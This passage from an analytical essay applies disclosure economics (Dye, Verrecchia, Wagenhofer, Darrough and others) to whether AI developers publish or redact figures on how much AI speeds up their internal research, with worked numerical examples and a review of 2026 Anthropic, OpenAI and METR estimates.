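Rivals can also learn from the decision to withhold. After the developer publishes its headline figure, rivals see a 40% chance that it used method A. If developers that used A always withheld the breakdown and all others always published it, a missing breakdown would prove that the method was A. If half of the others also withheld it, a missing breakdown would raise rivals' estimate to 57%, and they would copy. Their estimate would stay below 50% only if more than two-thirds of the others withheld it.

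The secret is therefore safer if developers routinely redact all breakdowns, including the dull ones. But a developer with a flattering and harmless breakdown would like to show it to investors, so it is tempted to break this routine, just as it would be tempted to break a promise of silence.

Investors may be more forgiving about missing details once they have seen a good headline figure. *When Public Signals Backfire*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, studies how people decide whether to disclose what they know when their audience already has a related public signal. In the laboratory experiment, senders disclosed less as the public signal became more favourable, and the audience's guesses about undisclosed information rose towards the signal. The audience could end up knowing less than it would have without the signal. A published multiplier might similarly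 lead investors to think too well of a company that withholds the breakdown. However, the model assumes a partly naive audience, and professional investors may be harder to mislead.

Another experiment suggests that having more than one fact to disclose can also help the audience. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, Farina and Leccese (2025) found that senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could reveal two attributes instead of one, and traced this to the senders' expectations. Neither experiment included a competitor who could profit from the disclosure, so they are relevant to pressure from investors but not to proprietary costs.

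The accounting paper *Disclosure Substitution* models a manager who can redact parts of a detailed mandatory report and volunteer an aggregate figure, such as an earnings forecast. An AI developer that publishes a headline speedup figure and a redacted report is in a similar position. Each type of disclosure has its own cost, and managers who redact the details are more likely to volunteer the aggregate. If the same holds for AI, a published speedup figure is not evidence that a developer is open about the rest, and may accompany heavier redaction.

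Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2022), in *Does Voluntary Non-earnings Disclosure Substitute for Redacted Proprietary Contract Information?*, suggest that earnings disclosures may not be specific enough to replace redacted contract terms, particularly in research and development and licence contracts. They found that firms that redacted volunteered more earnings and non-earnings information, but that only certain non-earnings disclosures reduced the extra uncertainty that came with redaction. An aggregate speedup multiplier is about as unspecific as an earnings figure, so it may be no better at making up for withheld detail.

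### When the law requires more

Citing Dye, Verrecchia notes in a survey that requiring firms to disclose more may increase their incentive to volunteer more. The copying example shows one way this could happen. If a law forces the developer to publish its breakdown, rivals go to 70% and copy A. The developer has then already suffered the loss, so further facts that point to A do it no more harm, and it may as well publish any that impress investors.

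A weaker law could do the opposite. Suppose it requires only the minor fact about when the gains began. Rivals move to 40% and nobody copies. But the headline multiplier, which was safe to publish before, would now take rivals to 51%, so the developer stops publishing it and investors lose the more useful of the two facts. A requirement can therefore draw out more information or less, depending on how close it brings rivals to copying, which legislators would find very hard to judge.

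Companies also have some control over how they comply. Dye (1985), in *Strategic Accounting Choice and the Effects of Alternative Financial Reporting*, assumes that a firm chooses among permitted reporting methods partly to protect its proprietary information, and examines what happens when regulators demand "more detailed" reports. If a developer had to report "a speedup" but the term had no fixed definition, it could choose the definition that revealed the least to rivals. Einhorn (2005), in *The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that mandatory disclosures play a crucial part in what firms disclose voluntarily, and illustrates this with the choice between aggregated and disaggregated disclosure.

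### If investors can't check the headline

Dye's results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. He acknowledged that many other studies assume they cannot, and began defending his assumption by observing that managers learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets. An auditor can inspect a budget, but a speedup figure depends on how fast the research would have gone without AI, which no document records.

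When verification is weak, the developer may not benefit from publishing only the harmless headline figure. If investors don't believe the figure, it adds nothing to the valuation, and the developer has to choose between publishing nothing and publishing a breakdown that prompts competitors to copy its work.

The analysis changes more fundamentally if developers can also exaggerate. Economists call costless claims that nobody can check "cheap talk". Verrecchia cites research in which an audience of both investors and competitors can make such claims more credible. A developer wants investors to think its methods are superb, but it may not want rivals to think so, because they might copy them. A boast is more believable when it carries that risk. The same research finds that the manager still doesn't reveal everything in a single encounter, although reputation may be enough to produce full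 disclosure over repeated encounters.

Rivals, unlike investors, can check a method by trying it. In the copying example, a rival needed to be 50% sure that A worked because it had to pay the full 50 before finding out. Suppose it could first run a trial costing 5 to find out. A success would be worth 50 after the cost of copying, so the trial would be worthwhile whenever the rival thought A had more than a 10% chance of working. A remark about method that is too vague to sway any investor could then be enough to make a rival run the trial.

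## Where the cost comes from: how rivals react

Publishing good news usually costs a developer money only if someone else acts on it, for example by copying its method or cutting prices. The fixed cost *c* doesn't depend on that reaction, so news worth 30 and news worth 90 cost the same to publish. Smith thinks a fixed cost may suit some cases, such as details that help competitors develop technology without changing how much they produce. Anthropic's redacted evidence may be one of these cases. But rivals have more reason to respond to a large speedup than to a small one. Once the cost depends on the news, developers no longer always publish the best news and withhold the worst.

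### A cost that grows with the news

Suppose publishing costs a developer a share *k* of what it is worth, because rivals work harder to erode a bigger lead. A developer worth *x* then gets (1 − *k*)*x* if it publishes. If values are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold condition becomes

(1 − *k*)*t* = *t*/2

Unless *k* is exactly one half, only *t* = 0 satisfies this. If *k* is 0.4 and everyone starts out silent, investors value each developer at 50. The developer worth 100 would get 60 by publishing, so it publishes, as does everyone worth more than about 83. The average value of the silent developers then falls to about 42, so everyone worth more than about 69 publishes too. This continues until every developer has published, as with free disclosure, but here each one loses 40% of its value.

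If *k* is 0.6, the developer worth 100 would get only 40 by publishing, compared with 50 from silence, so nobody publishes. Total silence is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by acting differently, whenever *k* is more than one half. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because if investors value silence at zero, a developer worth 10 prefers the 4 it gets from publishing. But full disclosure is fragile here, because if developers worth less than 1 fell silent, investors would value silence at 0.5, and every developer worth up to 1.25 would then prefer silence. The cutoff would rise by a quarter in each round until nobody published.

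A smaller share can also deter publication if publishing has a fixed cost. The threshold is then 2*c*/(1 − 2*k*), where *c* is the fixed cost and *k* is the share of the developer's value lost by publishing. With a fixed cost of 15 and no proportional loss, the threshold is 30. It rises to 50 if publishing also takes 20% of the developer's value, and at 35% it reaches 100, so nobody publishes.

### A rival that reacts only to good enough news

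Wagenhofer's 1990 paper *Voluntary Disclosure with a Strategic Opponent* includes a rival who decides whether to act against a firm. Suijs (1999) restates the model in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*. The firm knows its value and either publishes it truthfully, at no direct cost, or stays silent. Investors and the rival then revise their beliefs. The rival can take an action that costs the firm a fixed sum, but the rival profits from it only if the firm is valuable enough, so it acts only when its estimate of that value reaches a certain level.

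Suppose, using invented numbers, that rivals react to any published value of 60 or more, and the reaction costs the developer 55. In one equilibrium, only developers worth between about 49 and 60 publish.

| Developer's worth | Valuation if it publishes | Valuation if silent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 49.4 | silent |
| 55 | 55 | 49.4 | publishes |
| 60 | 5 | 49.4 | silent |
| 80 | 25 | 49.4 | silent |
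| 100 | 45 | 49.4 | silent |

The figure of 49.4 comes from requiring investors to be right on average. If investors value a silent developer at *s*, the silent developers are those worth less than *s*, who average *s*/2, and those worth 60 to 100, who average 80. Their overall average is (*s*²/2 + 40 × 80)/(*s* + 40), and setting this equal to *s* gives *s* ≈ 49.4. Rivals don't react to silence because 49.4 is below 60, even though about 45% of the silent developers are worth 60 or more.

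Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. If everyone expects all developers to publish and assumes that a silent one is worthless, even the developer worth 60 publishes, because it prefers getting 5 to getting nothing. Suijs notes that full disclosure is always an equilibrium in Wagenhofer's model. This example also has a third equilibrium, in which only developers worth less than about 5.3, or between 60 and about 60.3, stay silent.

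There are several equilibria because the value of silence depends on who else is silent. When the best developers stay silent, they raise the average of the silent group enough to make their own silence worthwhile. When investors expect the best developers to publish, they value silent developers so low that the best would rather publish and bear the reaction. Developers as a group prefer the mostly silent outcome, where no rival reacts and the average valuation is 50. With full disclosure, 40% of them lose 55 each and the average is 28. But they can't choose what investors expect. *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition* (Ackert, Church and Sankar, 1998) reports that King and Wallin (1995) tested Wagenhofer's setting in an experiment with an opponent whose behavior was fixed in advance, and that the results fitted partial disclosure better than full disclosure.

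Good developers stay silent only if their rivals' reaction would cost them a lot. In this example, if it cost them less than about 42, full disclosure would be the only equilibrium. The best developers would publish and accept the loss, which would lower the average of the silent group and lead the rest to publish too.

Suijs adds a fixed cost of publishing to the cost of rivals' reactions and finds that even a small fixed cost rules out full disclosure. On a scale of 0 to 100, a fixed cost of 10 makes total silence an equilibrium if rivals start to react at a level above 50 and no higher than 60, and their reaction costs the developer at least 40. Without rivals, total silence would require a fixed cost of 50. A developer that must pay for an outside evaluation and also fears its competitors may therefore publish nothing, even if neither cost alone would silence it. In some of Suijs's other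 equilibria, rivals react to silence, and weak developers may then pay to publish bad news so that rivals don't react.

### Newcomers deciding whether to enter

Darrough and Stoughton (1990), in *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game*, studied an established firm that has either good or bad news. Investors set its share price, and one potential competitor decides whether to enter its market. Good news raises the share price but may attract the competitor, and bad news has the opposite effects.

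Suppose a developer is worth 80 with good news and 40 with bad news. A rival will enter the market if it thinks good news is at least 50% likely, and its entry would lower the developer's value by 50. If outsiders think good news is only 30% likely, the rival stays out and investors value a silent developer at 52. The developer then stays silent whatever its news, because publishing good news would attract the rival and leave it worth 80 − 50 = 30, while publishing bad news would leave it worth 40. If outsiders think good news is 60% likely, the rival enters unless it learns the news is bad, so a silent developer is worth 64 − 50 = 14. A developer with bad news does better to publish it, which keeps the rival out and leaves the developer worth 40. Outsiders can then infer that a silent developer has good news, so they learn the news either way.

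Smith similarly summarises the paper as finding that firms end up disclosing their information when outsiders are optimistic or entry is cheap, but can stay silent when outsiders are pessimistic or entry is expensive. In AI, the potential entrants are companies that have money and chips but have not yet built a research programme around AI agents. If they already expect AI to speed up research, publishing a multiplier changes few of their decisions and does the developer little harm. The harm would be greater if most of them still doubted the speedup.

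Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, later accepted Verrecchia's objection that entry models exaggerate how well bad news keeps competitors out. The models' results also depend on what the news is about. In Orhun (2011), *Voluntary Disclosure with a Potential Competitor*, the established firm knows both market demand and its own costs. Newcomers most want to enter when demand and the incumbent's costs are both high. Every other type of firm discloses what it knows so that newcomers don't mistake it for a high-demand, high-cost firm, and full disclosure is the only equilibrium in which firms don't randomise. If the firm also needs to borrow, there is another equilibrium in which a firm with low demand and high costs stays silent, because lenders then confuse it with a more profitable firm.

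News of a large speedup from methods anyone could use would do the most to encourage newcomers to enter AI. A developer whose lead is hard to copy would want newcomers to know how hard copying it would be.

### Rivals already in the market

Darrough's own model has two firms that already compete. Each may learn something about demand, which affects both firms, or about its own costs. The firms then choose either how much to produce (Cournot competition) or what price to charge (Bertrand competition).

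A simplified version of the Cournot case shows why the type of news matters. Two developers sell identical services, and the price minus unit cost is 120 minus their combined output. Each earns the most by producing half the difference between 120 and the other's output, so each produces 40 and earns 40 × 40 = 1,600. One developer then learns good news worth 30 per unit, and the other suspects nothing.

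If the news is that demand is higher for both developers, the informed developer can stay silent and earn 3,025 by producing 55 while its rival still produces 40. If it publishes, the rival expands, both produce 50, and each earns 2,500, so publishing costs the informed developer 525.

If the news is instead that the informed developer's own costs have fallen by 30 per unit, it again earns 3,025 by staying silent. If it publishes, the rival expects it to produce more and cuts its own output to 30. The informed developer then produces 60 and earns 3,600, which is 575 more than it earns by staying silent. The proprietary cost is therefore negative, although the news is worth the same 30 per unit in both cases.

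When firms compete on price, the effects of disclosure reverse. If a rival learns that demand is high, it raises its price, which helps the firm that published. If it learns that the firm's costs are low, it expects the firm to cut its price and lowers its own, which hurts the firm.

| Good news about | If rivals choose quantities | If rivals choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for everyone | *c* is positive, because the rival expands | *c* is negative, because the rival raises its price |
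| The developer's own costs | *c* is negative, because the rival cuts back | *c* is positive, because the rival cuts its price |

Smith suggests that Cournot competition describes markets where firms can't easily change production, and Bertrand competition describes markets where they can. AI developers compete in both ways, since they order chips and data centres long in advance but can change the price of a model overnight. It is just as unclear what kind of news a speedup is. It resembles a fall in one developer's costs if no other developer can achieve it, and a rise in demand if it shows everyone that AI research has become more profitable. Smith thinks the most important question may be whether good news for the firm is good or bad news for its competitors. He mentions significant technological progress as news that might lead competitors to produce less. If a speedup had that effect,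 the developer would want to publish it.

Firms that compete on price have most reason to hide low costs when customers see little difference between their products. Darrough calculated how much news about its costs a firm would publish if its rival knew it had some. On a scale where 0 means unrelated products and 1 means identical ones, the firm would publish nearly all its news at 0.4, about 75% at 0.8, 24% at 0.95 and 5% at 0.99. It would mostly publish news of high costs, because a rival that learns of them raises its own prices. If customers come to treat the leading AI models as interchangeable, developers that compete on price would have strong reasons to hide how cheaply they can improve them.

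The firms in Darrough's model care only about profits from selling products, and the paper discusses investors informally. When publishing good news would help a firm against its rival, the firm has reason to tell both investors and the rival. When publishing would hurt its competitive position, the firm wants to tell investors but keep the news from its rival. Verrecchia's *c* represents this conflict.

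Ackert and colleagues tested part of this theory with students who played competing producers for money. A "manager" who learned the unit cost could reveal it to an "opponent", and both chose how much to produce. When both players had the same cost, managers revealed high costs more often than low ones. Opponents produced less after learning that costs were high, and more after learning that they were low. When the cost was the manager's alone, theory predicted that managers would often reveal low costs to make opponents cut back. Managers didn't show this pattern, and opponents' output didn't respond. The experiments support the idea that news about a whole industry can help a rival, but not the idea that news of a firm's own strength makes a rival cut back. When opponents knew for certain that managers had the information, theory predicted full disclosure, but managers stayed silent more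 than half the time.

In Darrough's model, a firm's costs are a matter of luck. Jiang and Xiong (2025), in *Disclosing Endogenous Cost Information*, let firms invest in lowering their costs, and found that firms then tend to disclose them whether they compete on price or quantity. Firms that compete on price disclose to show that they are not investing too aggressively, which keeps prices high. Firms that compete on quantity disclose to show that they are investing heavily, and both firms earn less profit than if neither had disclosed. Research speed also results from investment, so this model may fit AI developers better than Darrough's. But it predicts less redaction in industries that prioritise cutting costs, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. A likely reason is that rivals in these models change their output, prices or investment but do not copy the innovation.

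### When knowing more also costs more

These models mostly treat what a developer knows as separate from what it would lose by publishing. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) let the two rise together in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*. A company with a large capital project is more likely to have private forecasts about it, and would also lose more if competitors read them. Investors are more suspicious of a firm's silence when they think it probably has information, which encourages disclosure, but the higher cost discourages it.

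Let *q* be the chance that a developer has measured its speedup, and let *c* be the cost of publishing as a fraction of the range of values. If values are spread evenly, the share of all developers that publish is 1 − *cq* − √(1 − *q* + *c*²*q*²). In the table, the cost, measured on the scale of 0 to 100, rises with *q*.

| Chance that the developer has measured its speedup | Cost of publishing | Share of all developers that publish |
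|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 9% |
| 40% | 20 | 14% |
| 60% | 30 | 16% |
| 80% | 40 | 13% |
| 100% | 50 | 0% |

Disclosure first rises because more developers have a speedup figure to publish, then falls because the proprietary cost of publishing becomes too high. Among developers that have measured their speedup, the share that publishes falls throughout, from 43% to zero. Verrecchia and colleagues found the same rise and fall in data on companies' capital investments and sales to major customers.

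AI developers could follow a similar path, publishing more about their speedup while AI does a small part of the research and less once it does most of it. A developer that hands more of its research to AI agents can record what they do and so learn more about its own speedup, but a rival would also learn more from those records. If developers publish few figures, they could know either little about their speedup or a great deal.

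### What a rival developer could do

A rival's most direct reaction is to copy a method, which makes *c* positive because the developer paid to discover something that its rival gets more cheaply. Companies in other industries seem to fear this. Berger's *Breaking it Down* presents evidence that firms withhold detailed breakdowns of their costs to protect cost innovations from rivals. In a survey experiment, managers of 1,257 listed American companies indicated that they would invest less in such innovations if they had to publish the breakdowns.

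A rival that can't work out the method from a publication might hire the researchers who invented it. This also makes *c* positive, since the developer either loses staff or pays more to keep them. But publishing an impressive speedup may also attract researchers to the developer. The net effect probably depends on whether the publication makes it easy to identify the few people whose knowledge matters.

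Rivals might also move computing power from other work into AI-run research. If this helps them catch up, *c* is positive. But if they take the computing power from serving customers, they have less to sell for a while, and the developer may win some of those customers. *c* could even be negative if the research then fails, for example because the published gain depended on tools the rivals don't have.

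Unlike copying, speeding up doesn't require a rival to learn anything about the method. The rival may simply spend more and release sooner if the news convinces it that the race will end earlier than it had thought. *c* is then positive, but perhaps small if the race is already intense. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms competing to be the first to invest in a risky project. When the firms are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, the race uses up all the gains, so another reason to hurry would reduce profits little further.

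If a rival gives up, *c* is negative. Giving up can be as limited as abandoning one line of research or licensing another company's model instead of training its own. A developer could encourage this by publishing how far ahead it is or how much it plans to build, but this could also show rivals that the market is worth competing for. Matsuno (2024) models this dilemma for a market leader deciding whether to publish its production plan. Publishing the plan can make a follower hold back, but it also reveals how much demand the leader expects, so the leader sometimes conceals the plan.

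Rivals may react differently to the same publication, and *c* is the sum of the effects. Suppose one rival copies a method, which costs the developer 12, another speeds up, which costs it 6, and a third gives up, which gains it 8. Then *c* is 10, and with an even spread from 0 to 100, the threshold is 20. If three rivals gave up instead of one, *c* would be −6 and even the worst developer would publish. A negative cost seems unlikely when the rivals are the largest AI developers, which have already invested too much to give up easily. It is more plausible when the main readers are smaller developers or companies that have not yet decided to enter.

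## Aggregate multipliers: what a rival learns from one number

Rivals may copy, speed up or give up after reading a speedup figure, depending partly on what the figure measures. Anthropic and OpenAI published several headline figures about AI in their own research between June and September 2026. Most count code, opinions, agent hours or tasks, and few describe the speed of research as a whole.

### What the developers published

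In June, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code into its shared codebase each day as in 2024. Anthropic wrote of the "typical" engineer, but the figure is an average over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months. The baseline is slightly unclear, because the article elsewhere gives it as 2021 to 2025, and output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025. Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the merged code to its model Claude. It warned that counting lines measures quantity rather than quality, and that human code review had become a new bottleneck.

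The March staff poll, whose median answer was a fourfold gain, asked about output "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". This wording excludes work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic discounted the answers because respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and because METR had found that developers can overestimate such gains. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk, citing its sample size, framing and question granularity.

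According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic may have chosen a doubling as the reference point because of its safety policy, which, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), sets a threshold at compressing two years of past AI progress into one.

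The estimates then rose. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speedup of at least 1.5 from the system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model. The doubled pace that METR reported in November is measured relative to Anthropic's own past pace and also reflects causes other than AI, so it doesn't contradict the August statement.

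In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time, whether or not the agent achieves anything. The median researcher used more than $600 a day of inference at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures. People had also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

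In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's part in it on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was rated at the level of collaboration with AI or higher, and none of it was fully autonomous.

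The same share of tasks led by Claude, which the index measures, is compatible with different speedups. Suppose that every task used to take the same amount of human time, and that the 26% led by Claude now take none. Staff would get through the work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast if AI made no difference to the remaining tasks, and 2.7 times as fast if it also doubled their speed on those tasks.

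### From lines of code to research speed

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR used the eightfold code figure to estimate *researcher uplift* at Anthropic. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had probably produced an uplift of more than 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

The calculation treats research as a product of two inputs, code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI has not sped up the other half, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and that researchers divide their time to best help their research. In the simplest version, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function, eight times the code with the same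 amount of everything else multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

The result could depend on how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case and lower when extra code helps little without more of everything else. Kwa repeated the calculation for a range of elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Code per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
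|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If the elasticity is low, researchers shift time from coding to other work, so an eightfold increase in code output implies a very large gain in productivity per hour of coding. If the elasticity is high, they shift time into coding, and a smaller hourly gain explains the same increase. The uplift is similar either way, partly by coincidence, because the elasticity has almost no effect on it when code output has risen by a factor of *e*² (about 7.4), which is close to 8.

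Kwa's assumption that all code is equal is harder to defend. If AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when allowed to use AI. With a rough middle value of 1.83, Anthropic's real code output would have risen about 4.4 times, and the uplift would be between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write code that is barely useful, or spend more time coding because AI has made it more fun.

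Nate Rush, also at METR, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and low-value code accounts for roughly another factor of two, real output has risen only about 2.5-fold and, in Rush's words, "the argument falls apart". Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. A commenter on the forum copy of Kwa's note said that AI had made it possible to test more product ideas, but that good ones turned up about as often as before.

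The speed of AI research depends on computing power as well as researcher uplift, so even a correct uplift figure would not give the overall speedup. Kwa uses a rule suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which, if computing power is held constant, the overall speedup is the researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.5 then gives an overall speedup of about 1.66, and doubling the speed of research would require an uplift of about 3.5. This would reconcile Anthropic's eightfold code figure with its statement in August that research was not yet twice as fast.

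Others convert uplift to overall speedup very differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, guesses that doubling overall speed would need an uplift of about 5. It also quotes an Anthropic estimate that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift the company observed, or about 40 if the observed uplift was 4. If overall speedup is a fixed power of uplift, a true fourfold uplift would correspond to an overall speedup of 2.1 under Greenblatt's rule, 1.8 under Redwood's guess and 1.3 under Anthropic's estimate.

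Kwa's note, written without access to Anthropic, used the code figure to reach an estimate in July that was consistent with what the company said in August. Rivals therefore probably learned little from the August statement that they couldn't have worked out themselves. The calculation also didn't reveal any method that a rival could copy.

### What a rival could do with each number

At the most basic level, a rival could learn that automating research is worthwhile. Some well-informed people had doubted this. Mowshowitz says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The largest developers are less likely to be surprised, because they have their own records. A company with plenty of chips and few research agents has more to learn, but it doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's figures. It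 can buy access to coding agents and test them with its own staff, although the models on sale may be weaker than those a developer uses internally.

OpenAI's spending figures are easier to act on than its 3.1 ratio. A rival whose median researcher uses $50 of inference a day now knows that the median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600, and might raise its own limits. It can also combine the two spending figures to calculate a minimum for total use. In a group of 1,000 researchers, 100 would use at least $7,000 each a day and another 400 at least $600 each, for a total of at least $940,000 a day. With an estimate of OpenAI's research headcount, which Chan and colleagues say outsiders can partly piece together from sources such as LinkedIn, the rival could calculate a minimum for the company's internal use of agents. It would still have to guess how far customer prices exceed the cost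 of the computing power.

A rival can also use a figure to judge its own standing if it can measure the same thing. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained its methods so that other frontier labs could use them. A rival that repeated the exercise and found AI leading 10% of its work would conclude that it was behind, but it would not know why. It might put more money into agents, or decide that Anthropic's grading was generous. The other figures are harder to compare. No rival can convert 3.1 agent-workdays into a share of tasks led by AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that even METR's estimate, after eleven weeks of work with internal data, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

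Developers have recently published pretraining loss curves, a more direct measure of their standing. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training, and plotting it for successive models shows how fast a developer has improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve in November 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied in December with Anthropic's, noting that labs rarely share this kind of data. A loss curve doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of more computing power or better human ideas, but it probably gives a rival a better idea of who is ahead than a productivity poll does. Both companies said they published their curves to help the industry agree on limits. Their decision to publish suggests that they thought the competitive harm was bearable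 or that this purpose justified it.

The staff poll is the least useful to a rival, which can ask its own researchers the same question. Their answers will be no easier to interpret than Anthropic's.

### How sensitive are these measures?

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and rated how sensitive each would be for a company to share. The most relevant are below.

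| Metric | Sensitivity | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys on productivity | Low | Answers are subjective and offer limited competitive intelligence |
| Compute efficiency (how much less computing power the same performance needs each year) | Low to moderate | Leaders may advertise it, while laggards may not want to show where they stand |
| Researchers' time by activity | Low to moderate | It shows what AI is automating, and detailed breakdowns could reveal priorities or weaknesses |
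| Capital share (computing costs as a share of research spending) | Moderate | It shows the basic structure of spending, but no specific techniques |
| Distribution of computing power | High | It reveals resources relative to competitors, and research productivity |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | High | It probably reveals internal decision-making and strategy |

These ratings are Chan and colleagues' judgments, and nobody has observed what a company lost by publishing any of these metrics. "Sensitivity" is also broader than the proprietary cost *c*, because it includes embarrassment, employees' privacy and public alarm as well as help to competitors. Still, the order fits the analysis above, because the metrics rated lowest describe results, while those rated highest describe what a company has and how it chooses to use it.

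None of the 14 corresponds exactly to Anthropic's 26% index, which combines elements of several. The single percentage looks closer to a staff survey than to a description of the company's strategy, but separate scores for the 378 narrow task categories behind it would show a rival which parts of research Anthropic had automated.

### How large the cost can be

A rough calculation suggests that *c* is small for a headline figure. If the figure has a 5% chance of persuading each of three rivals to invest more in research agents, and each rival persuaded costs the developer $10 billion, the expected cost is $1.5 billion. If the figure could move investors' valuation of the developer by a standard deviation of $20 billion, *c*/*σ* is 0.075, and practically every developer publishes under the bell-curve version of Verrecchia's model. Raising the chance to 20% increases the cost to $6 billion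 and the ratio to 0.3, but fewer than 1% of developers would stay silent.

These numbers are invented, and the $20 billion assumes that investors take the figure seriously. They may not if it is a count of lines of code or a poll of the developer's own employees. If the figure could move valuations by only $3 billion, an expected cost of $1.5 billion would lead about 13% of developers to withhold it, and a cost of $6 billion would lead about 97% to do so. Developers may therefore withhold a headline figure even when rivals would learn very little from it, if investors would also learn very little.

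Disclosing these figures may even benefit the developers, because they sell the tools that produce the gains. OpenAI repeated its 3.1 figure in an article about what customers can do with its products, and Fortune (2026) reported it two days after its release. Reading that a company's own researchers use its coding agents all day can help persuade customers to buy them. Chan and colleagues expect some companies to share good survey results for recruiting and marketing.

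OpenAI nevertheless said that it would balance openness about its progress against the need to protect proprietary information, so it presumably expects the cost to rise as it reports more. One reason it might rise is that breakdowns by team or research stage point rivals towards particular methods. OpenAI has already published one such breakdown, showing how much its staff used agents for different kinds of work. Code was the largest category in January, technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown notably by August, and high-level planning remained a minimal share. OpenAI also said that attendance had declined at several teams' office hours for researchers who needed help with experiments, and that one team had since stopped holding them. A rival could take this as a hint to try agents on its own infrastructure problems first. But the categories are broad, and usage doesn't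 show where agents save the most time.

Frequent updates also reveal more than a single figure. Kwa reads Anthropic's quarterly chart as showing code output per person at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The largest jump came when staff had access to Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, which suggests that the model mattered more than any reorganisation of the work. Kwa also used that jump to argue that wordier code could not explain most of the increase, which the eightfold total alone would not show. With weekly figures, a rival might be able to match smaller jumps to particular tools or hires.

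A lagging developer may face a higher cost than a leader that publishes the same metric, because customers might leave after seeing the gap and researchers might become easier to hire away. But its silence would be weak evidence of a higher cost, since in the threshold model a developer with poor news stays silent even when *c* is the same for everyone. To tell whether a high cost or poor news explains the silence, an outsider would need to find a developer that withheld a strong figure.

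## Techniques behind the speedup, and what was redacted

Anthropic let METR publish good news in November 2026, so the redactions probably weren't meant to hide bad news. Anthropic's explanation was that the evidence could speed up other developers, which is most plausible for evidence about methods.

### Why methods are costly to publish

Dye (1986) calls information proprietary if publishing it lowers a firm's future cash flows. Publishing a speedup multiplier does this only if a rival believes the figure, spends more on AI-run research as a result, and then finds a method that works. A rival that reads a description of the method can test it immediately.

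Testing an idea that is known to work usually costs much less than searching for one. Suppose a developer tries 20 ideas, each test uses $50 million of computing power, and one idea works. The search costs $1 billion, but a rival that learns which idea worked can confirm it for $50 million. A rival that had the same 20 ideas would save just as much from a list of the 19 failures.

Some methods are harder to copy. The tools that generated a thousand training environments for one frontier company would take a rival months to rebuild, even with a good description. Publication does the most damage when a method is hard to discover but easy to apply, such as a change to a training recipe that can be described in a paragraph.

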